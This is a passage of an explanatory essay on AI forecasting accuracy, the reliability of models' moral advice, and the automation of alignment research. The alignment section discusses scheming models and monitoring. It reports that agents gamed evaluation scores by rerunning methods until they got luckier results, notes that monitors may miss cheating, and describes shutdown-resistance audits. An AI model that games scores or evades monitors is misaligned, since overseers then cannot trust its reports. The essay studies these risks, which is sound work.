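Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 Polymarket questions from after the training period.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The best model trained on the 10,000 market questions alone scored 0.199, so some of the improvement probably came from combining seven forecasts and from the extra generated questions. All the models did clearly worse than the market price, which reflects the judgment of many traders with money at stake.

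Afifi and colleagues went further by letting the model do its own research during training. They trained a small open model on 2,113 questions and tested it on 265 others, without showing it the market price. It scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the paper presents this as beating every frontier model it tested. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all of them. The traders scored 0.189 on the same questions, so the questions were at least partly predictable. Training did reduce the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and taught it to give an answer nearly every time.

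Other results are more encouraging. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on events that had already resolved. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a model trained this way scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen, better than the 0.211 scored by a much larger model without this training. The trained model later reached first place on a live leaderboard for sports forecasts. *OpenForecaster* reports that forecasting practice also improved calibration on science and factual questions, so some of what a model learns about its own uncertainty seems to carry over.

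Betting results are mixed. In a simulation by Turtel and colleagues, one-share bets on every test question earned $52 with their model's forecasts and $39 with o1's. A model can profit even if the market is more accurate overall, if the model is right often enough when the two disagree. But *ForecastGym* (2026) simulated trades by four newer models that had not seen the price, and all four lost money. They lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar when they sold at the next checkpoint and 4 to 6 cents when they held their shares until the question resolved, though the smaller losses could have been chance.

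### Models against human forecasters

Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of the best AI systems, or bots, with a team of its top human forecasters, the Pros. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, so neither leaked outcomes nor copying can explain the results. In the table, zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

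| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Metaculus describes the spring 2026 result, from 99 questions, as a narrow win for the Pros that was not statistically significant. Individually, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. The bots that did well went beyond ordinary chatbots, typically running several searches and combining several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots all used one simple prompt, and the best of them finished outside the top ten.

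In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. With so many entrants, luck helps decide who finishes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, described earlier Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head tests.

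The third comparison is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The organisers acknowledge that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. They plan to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

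Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. The systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the price for some questions, and forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

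*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices they were given. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for testing so many entrants. The leading AI system and the typical superforecaster came closest. On these questions, then, repeating the price would have been a very strong strategy for people too.

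Copying the market price is sensible when there is one, but a company that asks whether its main supplier will go bankrupt usually has no market to consult. When Afifi and colleagues hid the price from frontier models, the models' Brier scores got worse by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the improvement from any training the researchers tried. A leaderboard score may therefore overstate how well a model will forecast a private question. A user can check by asking the model to forecast questions that will resolve within a few weeks, then comparing its scores with those from always forecasting the base rate.

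Decisions often depend on a conditional forecast, such as whether sales will rise if a company cuts its price. If the company keeps its price, the forecast can never be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article expected the systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, and thought they were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

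### Ten-year questions

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a commercial forecasting system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes the system had read numerous websites and put the chance at 7%. It gave sensible reasons, including the large number of viruses that cause colds and the long time it takes to turn research into a widely used product. It also warned that nobody measures colds well enough to confirm the result.

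Developers can train a model without waiting for outcomes only if the events happened after its training text ended and before today. For a new model, that period may be a few months. Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days before the outcome. To train a model on ten-year forecasts in 2026, developers would need one whose training text ended in 2016. The answers to thousands of questions about the following decade would also all depend on the same pandemic.

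Some ten-year questions have close precedents. For example, decades of records may show how often drugs in early testing reach patients, and a model could reasonably start from that figure. The number of colds has never been halved, so a model forecasting whether it will be has no comparable record to start from. Success on questions about next month does not show that the model can judge a ten-year question like this, since Tetlock's results suggest that even genuine experts may lack skill at long-range forecasting.

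A user can break the question into ones that resolve sooner, such as whether a particular treatment will enter large trials by 2028, and score each as it resolves. That would reveal some mistakes early, but it would not test the step from a successful trial to half as many colds. Even the result in 2040 would be weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If colds have not halved, the 7% forecast will score about 0.005 and a forecast of 20% will score 0.04, where lower is better, but a forecast of 0% will beat both even if success was always possible.

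## Ethical judgment, where no outcome settles the matter

A forecast about 2040 can eventually be checked against what happened, even if the result is weak evidence. But when someone tells a friend that her husband is having an affair, no later event settles whether telling her was right, even if the marriage ends or the friendship cools.

Applying the psychologists' conditions to moral judgment requires something that could serve as feedback. The main candidates are other people's approval, agreement with specialists, coherence with one's other judgments, and regret afterward.

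### Other people's approval

A model that is rewarded for approval learns what advice people like to receive. This improves its moral judgment only if people recognise good advice when they read it. Preference training relies on the same signal and has already taught models to flatter people.

The best-known study of models' moral advice, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), measured people's approval in two comparisons. The Decoder describes both in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 American adults slightly preferred moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo to those written by other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.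 They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

These ratings measure perceived expertise, as the study's title states. A rater who marks advice as "correct" is giving an opinion, and the researchers had no separate set of right answers to check it against. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly may struggle to accept an answer Appiah reached after long thought. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead.

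A similar dispute followed an earlier experiment. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the result to the model's style.

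In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) removed some of these weaknesses. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release, whereas GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the columns in the Dillion study. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

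On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. Raters who had to choose between the two replies chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The specialists chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so they may have had no preference.

A second experiment showed that approval can easily change for reasons unrelated to the advice. When Meincke and colleagues hid the sources, 46.3% of choices favoured the human's advice, compared with 53.2% when they labelled the sources.

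Even close agreement with public opinion can hide differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good or neutral ones as better. Such a model might correctly identify the worse of two offences but recommend too harsh a punishment for both.

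### Agreement with specialists

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx that learned from a medical ethicist. In each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied to each possible response: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then chose the right response, and the program searched for a rule that reproduced all her choices. Because the program needed one answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its own trainer would say.

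The value of learning a trainer's ethical judgments depends on whether the trainer judges well. That is hard to find out, a difficulty philosophers call the credentials problem. To tell whether an adviser's answer is right, people would already have to know the right answer, and then they wouldn't need the adviser. Medical advice is easier to check because a patient can see whether the treatment works.

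Sarah McGrath raises a related puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Most people will take a pharmacist's word that two drugs are dangerous together, but find it odd when someone relies only on an expert's word to conclude that eating meat is wrong. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, some people presumably know those facts better than others, and it is unclear why taking their word should seem odd.

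*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares moral deference to deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. On this account, the unease comes from having no reason to think the moral adviser knows better. The credentials problem would explain why such a reason is hard to find.

Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, reply that the arguments against moral expertise seem strong only because they focus on all-in judgments, or final verdicts on whether an act is right. Someone may be good at part of the task, such as noticing that a joke has humiliated a colleague, without being especially good at all-in judgments. This resembles the fractionated expertise of Kahneman and Klein's auditors. *A plea for moral deference* also rejects the objection that moral expertise does not exist.

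A non-expert can check some of an adviser's qualifications without knowing the right verdict. An adviser who contradicts herself must be wrong at least once. The non-expert can also compare her factual claims about the law or a treatment with other sources. Experience is relevant too, since a hospital ethicist who has attended 200 disputes about ending treatment has probably learned what families misunderstand and which compromises fail. These qualifications justify only limited trust, because an adviser can have all of them and still give the wrong weight to a patient's wishes.

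Cholbi (2018) sets a higher standard in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, arguing that expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. A non-expert would find that even harder to check. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what it consists of, and they have an interest in believing their training is useful.

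### Scoring the reasoning

Specialists who disagree about a verdict may still agree on what a good answer should consider. The *MoReBench* (2025) benchmark applies this idea to 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3, and a second specialist reviewed each set. A judge model marked which criteria a model's written reasoning satisfied. The table gives the averages for 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. The designers kept the other 500 private for later tests.

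| What the criteria ask for | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear and well-supported reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Practical help with the decision | 50.1% |
| Explaining how conflicting considerations fit together | 47.9% |

The scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics, programming, general knowledge or user preference (coefficients from −0.245 to 0.216), though with only 14 models these estimates are imprecise. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same family, possibly because they wrote out more of their reasoning, so the scores may partly reflect how much a model writes.

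The designers also checked whether the criteria favoured one side. Specialists wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. The designers wanted this impartiality, but it also means a user can't rely on a high score to decide which conclusion to act on.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the benchmark gave people and models different tasks. The specialists listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote an analysis. When Zhu and Lazar asked three frontier models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of what the specialists had listed, whereas the same models' analyses had scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the specialists' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should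 be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

This is good evidence that the benchmark underestimated how many moral considerations models can identify. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, also covered 81.2% of the specialists' considerations, while its analyses scored only 54.4%. Since such a weak model did nearly as well as the best ones, the measure may be too lenient. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer, and their lists mostly test whether a model knows them.

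### Coherence with other judgments

A non-specialist can check whether moral judgments are coherent, because a person who approves of a plan and a moment later also opposes it has made a mistake on any moral view. Learning from such mistakes would teach a model to apply the same standard to similar cases, but not whether the standard is right. A person can apply a prejudice consistently, just as a judge in the lens model can apply the wrong weights consistently.

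Models' moral verdicts still depend on how the question is asked. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, and the order and labels of the answers varied. Every model showed at least one bias. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly tended to choose the word "no" and the last option. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when the question was reversed, but it favoured affirmative verdicts however they were labelled.

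The same study suggests that models have fairly stable moral leanings that yes-or-no questions measure badly. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on a scale and, separately, state a decision in their own words. The two methods agreed closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Users are therefore likely to learn more by asking a model to state its decision in its own words than by asking for a yes or no.

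van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models, all now old, on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than chance variation, since the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when asked again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The instructions mattered even more, and verdicts under two structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. One of the differences was whether the model had to explain itself before or after giving its verdict.

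Not every change in a model's moral verdict is an error. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews evidence that people's moral judgments also depend on context, such as how close the people involved are to each other. Telling a story in the third person may also suggest different things about what happened. The order of two options carries no information about the case, so a verdict that changes with it is unreliable.

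Sources differ on whether people do better than models. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a strong yes-or-no bias and human participants did not. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says the general comparison is unsettled, because order and wording also affect people's moral judgments.

A training experiment shows that greater consistency does not necessarily improve judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small model write competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic literature. The same model then compared each pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

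| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model also wrote "must" and "should" more often and hedged less, so its advice would have sounded more confident. Training rewarded good arguments rather than coherence itself, so this is an indirect test of coherence as feedback. A larger model might also respond differently. Still, the result gives users a reason not to treat a firm, repeatable moral verdict as a sign of good judgment.

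### Regret after the event

In ethics, regret is the closest equivalent to the outcomes that train a nurse or a forecaster. A developer could ask users six months later whether they wished they had acted differently, and reward the advice that few regretted. The model would learn which choices people can live with, which is useful to know, especially for decisions that mainly affect the person asking.

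But regret depends heavily on luck and on who answers. Suppose a model advises 100 people to exaggerate an insurance claim and only three are caught. If the other 97 feel no regret, the model will learn that this was good advice 97% of the time. The people who pay higher premiums as a result would not be surveyed. People also tend to come to accept their choices, and those who do regret one can only guess how the alternative would have turned out, which is the kind of information Hogarth and colleagues' personnel manager also lacked.

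### What validity would mean in ethics

Validity in ethics depends on what counts as the outcome. A realist would say the outcome is a moral fact and the cues are features such as suffering, consent or a broken promise. On this view, ethics may have high validity, but nobody can measure it because there is no agreed record of moral facts to compare with the cues. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) sets out the sceptic's further challenge that moral facts may not exist, and that people might be unable to discover them if they did. Deep and lasting disagreement strengthens both worries.

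Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. Some, called constructivists, hold that what is right depends on what people would accept after suitable reflection. They could treat that acceptance as the outcome and partly measure it, for instance by asking people again after a week of discussion. Other anti-realists think moral judgments only express attitudes. They might say that cues can be valid for predicting someone's attitudes but not for establishing what is right.

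In a slave-owning society, a model might predict the slave owners' considered views perfectly. A moral realist would say it had learned the wrong thing. An anti-realist could also condemn those views, but on the basis of other values, not because the model had missed a moral fact. The two sides can still agree about the many factual questions a moral decision involves.

### One dilemma in parts

In one *MoReBench* dilemma, coaches fear that an AI chess tutor's instant feedback may weaken students' critical thinking. A school coach might ask a model whether the team should use the tutor before a spring tournament. That question has several parts, which differ in the feedback available on the model's answers.

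| Part of the question | Possible feedback | Reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules allow it? | The text of the rules | Accept the answer after reading the rule |
| Will the team play better this spring? | Results within weeks | Treat the answer as a forecast, and try the tutor with half the team |
| Will students think less independently in a year? | Chess problems solved without help, before and after | Treat the answer as a weaker forecast, and keep measuring |
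| Who and what else should the coach consider? | Students, parents and colleagues can point out omissions | Use the model's list as a checklist |
| How much does independent thinking matter compared with winning? | None that all sides accept | Read the model's arguments, but don't adopt its verdict on trust |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on this dilemma because it missed that relying too much on the tutor could weaken students' own thinking and hurt their results in the next tournament. GPT-5-mini identified this effect. *MoReBench* counts identifying it as moral reasoning, but match results could test whether it occurs. Some apparent failures of moral judgment are therefore factual mistakes, which ordinary feedback can correct.

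The coach can use the model's factual estimates without accepting its values. Suppose the model estimates that the tutor would raise the team's chance of reaching the final from 30% to 45% but lower the share of students who can solve hard problems unaided from 70% to 60%. Using the tutor is the better choice only if the coach values each percentage point of that share, or point of independence, at less than 1.5 points of the chance of reaching the final. If the loss were 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.75. The coach can use match results and practice problems to improve the estimates, but not to determine how much a point of independence is worth.

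The separation isn't perfect, because choosing what to measure already involves values. Solving chess problems unaided may not reflect the kind of independence a parent cares about. The coach can look for such gaps by asking the model to describe the decision from the point of view of a keen player, a weaker player and a parent. If its recommendation changes while its factual estimates stay the same, the model is probably weighing the values differently.

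Some moral questions are easier because nearly everyone agrees on the answer, whatever moral theory they hold. If the coach asked whether to falsify a student's results, few people would dispute a "no", and a model that reliably gave that answer would deserve some trust. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that unstable verdicts were concentrated in ambiguous cases, and that inconsistency in a model's own answers predicted them. Asking a model the same question several times can therefore help show whether a case is ambiguous.

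For the disputed part, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* proposes software that gathers the facts and consistently applies the user's own moral criteria. This suits an anti-realist better than a realist, who would worry that the criteria may be wrong. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes an adviser that instead questions the user's assumptions and leaves the decision to the user. A coach who gives independence more weight after such an exchange is relying on an argument that parents and colleagues can also examine.

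## Alignment research and other long projects

A long project usually has an outcome, unlike a disputed moral question. A drug works or fails, and a software product attracts users or doesn't. But these outcomes are few and come late, and each one depends on many choices, so neither a person nor a model can learn much from them.

A training run on short problems can include many thousands of graded attempts, such as the 128,000 in one experiment with *Reasoning Gym*. Research problems take far longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that use programs and other tools over many steps) six days and $3,000 of model use to answer one research question. An expert then needed days to grade the result. At that budget, 128,000 attempts would cost up to $384 million, and grading them at two days each would take about a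 thousand working years.

Expert grades are also noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This noise averages out across thousands of cases but not across a dozen.

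The number of choices in a project makes the problem worse. Suppose a project involves 100 independent choices, each adding one point to the final score if right, and researchers get each one right half the time. The other 99 choices make the score vary by about five points either way, which hides the effect of any single choice. To detect that one choice is worth a point, someone would have to compare about 400 finished projects, half with that choice right and half with it wrong.

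Developers can reduce this problem by giving feedback during the project. For example, a machine can check whether an experiment's code runs. But whether the experiment was worth running is usually a matter of opinion until the project is over, and sometimes for years afterwards.

### Outcomes that are unsafe to test

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Like other research, it is slow. For some of it, the most direct test of a method may also be too dangerous to carry out, as described in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

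The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients. A developer who wants a model to make money could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback but is riskier, though even at the last one an irresponsible company could fail several times and learn from it.

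Research on making models more capable also has fairly safe feedback, because a good idea eventually raises benchmark scores. The equivalent test for alignment would be to release a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Alignment researchers must rely on safer substitutes, such as experiments on weaker models or the opinions of reviewers. In Hogarth's terms, they learn in one setting and must act in another that they can't sample.

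Not all alignment work is like this. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after seeing the effects. One disagreement the note identifies is over how much people can learn from such experience about far more capable systems. If models improve in small steps, each model may be a reasonable guide to the next.

### The argument that errors will go undetected

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, with each generation helping to establish whether the next is safe to release. The paper argues that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents are scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

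Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. People can still supervise some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot state the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

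One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about alignment. A model may pass an honesty test, but someone still has to judge how well the result predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Another task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a weakness.

Suppose developers begin with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. They then read ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Treating the papers as independent makes the risk look fifty times smaller, even though no single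 paper contains a mistake.

Human researchers make such errors too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. A model trained on reviewers' opinions in 1880 would have learned to make the same error. Science usually recovers because later work exposes the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues, citing Kahneman and Klein, note that this correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, it might come only after the release of a dangerous system.

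They give four reasons to expect more undetected errors from AI researchers than from human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Finally, agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas separate human teams often make different ones. They add in the introduction that agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush and have more trouble spotting connections between results.

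The paper reports no experiment, and the support for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators support the point about human approval, and the errors that model judges have in common support the concern about shared mistakes. The point about arguments beyond human understanding concerns systems that don't exist yet. Agents are easier to review in one respect, because they leave complete logs of their work.

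### The case for going ahead

Jan Leike of Anthropic is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he concedes that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. But he thinks automated alignment research can get a long way without solving them, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of the field.

In an automated audit, for example, an auditing model puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown it could prevent by harming people, and a third model judges how the tested model responds. Leike reports that successive Claude models did considerably better on these audits during 2025, often because of simple changes to their training. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

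He also argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. They can check its work because it is in their own field. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, so could a system with their level of skill.

Leike suggests handling the parts that depend on research taste, such as choosing which question to pursue, by letting models try many things, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. He adds that taste currently takes a very small fraction of researchers' time. That is a good reason to expect large time savings. If judgment took 10% of the time and agents did everything else instantly, a team could finish ten times as many projects. But the team would then spend all its time on judgment, and a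 choice that takes an hour can determine whether months of other work were worthwhile. Repeating an experiment also won't correct a mistaken assumption behind it.

A reply published under Leike's essay objects that fuzzy choices arise in too many tasks for people to do them all themselves. A model writing code for an experiment makes dozens of these choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. If research agents all run on closely related models, the same subtle mistake could spread through the whole field, with no independent group to correct it.

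Most of these small choices probably don't affect a project's conclusion, and people can look for recurring mistakes while they still evaluate the important results. The objection is strongest when the small choices bias results in the same direction. For instance, agents might always leave out the same kind of awkward case, which would make every experiment look too favourable.

Part of the disagreement is about different kinds of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, understanding better what alignment means and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt considers experiments the most obvious fit for current agents. Leike's measurable examples mostly concern experiments and particular systems, while Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the judgment needed to get from the measurements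 to a decision.

### Training a model to seek the truth

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer suggests another way to handle work that people can't grade. Graders would judge how a model forms its beliefs instead of whether it reaches their own conclusion. They would ask, for example, whether it identified the important uncertainties and changed its view when the evidence changed. Clymer offers this as an answer to the worry that a model trained by confused people will repeat their confusions.

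Developers would choose questions on which they have no strong view, to keep their own opinions out of the grades. Clymer's example is how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate important decisions. The hope is that good habits learned on questions people can grade will carry over to harder ones.

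Clymer expects this to work only if the agents begin as mostly earnest workers and stay that way as their research gets more complex. An agent trying only to look reasonable would pass the same training, then tell people what they want to hear once they could no longer check its work.

Some commenters on the essay doubt that such training would scale. One notes that models still learn long tasks poorly without frequent intermediate feedback. Another says that "slop", the usual word for poor AI research, means work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work, so a grader of reasoning might miss it. Bowkis and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that nobody can measure whether a skill has carried over to a task they can't evaluate.

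Clymer suggests an indirect test. Developers could train a model on nothing published after 2020 and see whether it makes the discoveries that researchers made later. Success would be much better evidence than the carry-over from mathematics to conversation, but the test would cover only discoveries that people were able to recognise.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report the most favourable evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, and had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce them in small open models.

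Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and try again.

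The score was the proportion of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged across benchmarks using a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. Closing none of the gap on either benchmark gives zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving results on only one. Methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities did not count.

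The agents found an improvement for each of the ten failures. In every case, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so the choice of benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

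| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours for each failure | Up to eight hours |
| Methods scored for each failure | About 150 | About four |
| Could revise a method after seeing its score | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 for each agent | $150 for each person |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the conditions heavily favoured the agents, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores varied by three points through chance, the best one would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

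The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so experienced people's sense of direction added little here. However, every agent had access to a survey of published human research, and on some failures almost all of them settled on the method that dominated that research.

The check on other abilities was fairly weak, since it caught only drops in instruction-following of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning method's scores on that test fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

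A second monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed which cases counted as cheating and may miss tricks it would not recognise in its own work.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version reached 65% on an alignment audit, while the released model, with Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. These results give good support to Leike's claim that agents can make progress on the measurable parts of alignment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not test what Bowkis and colleagues fear. People had already done the fuzzy work of deciding which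 failures mattered and inspecting the benchmarks by hand, so the agents only had to raise the score.

### Two research questions without a benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents no such score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, and the original authors graded the resulting papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

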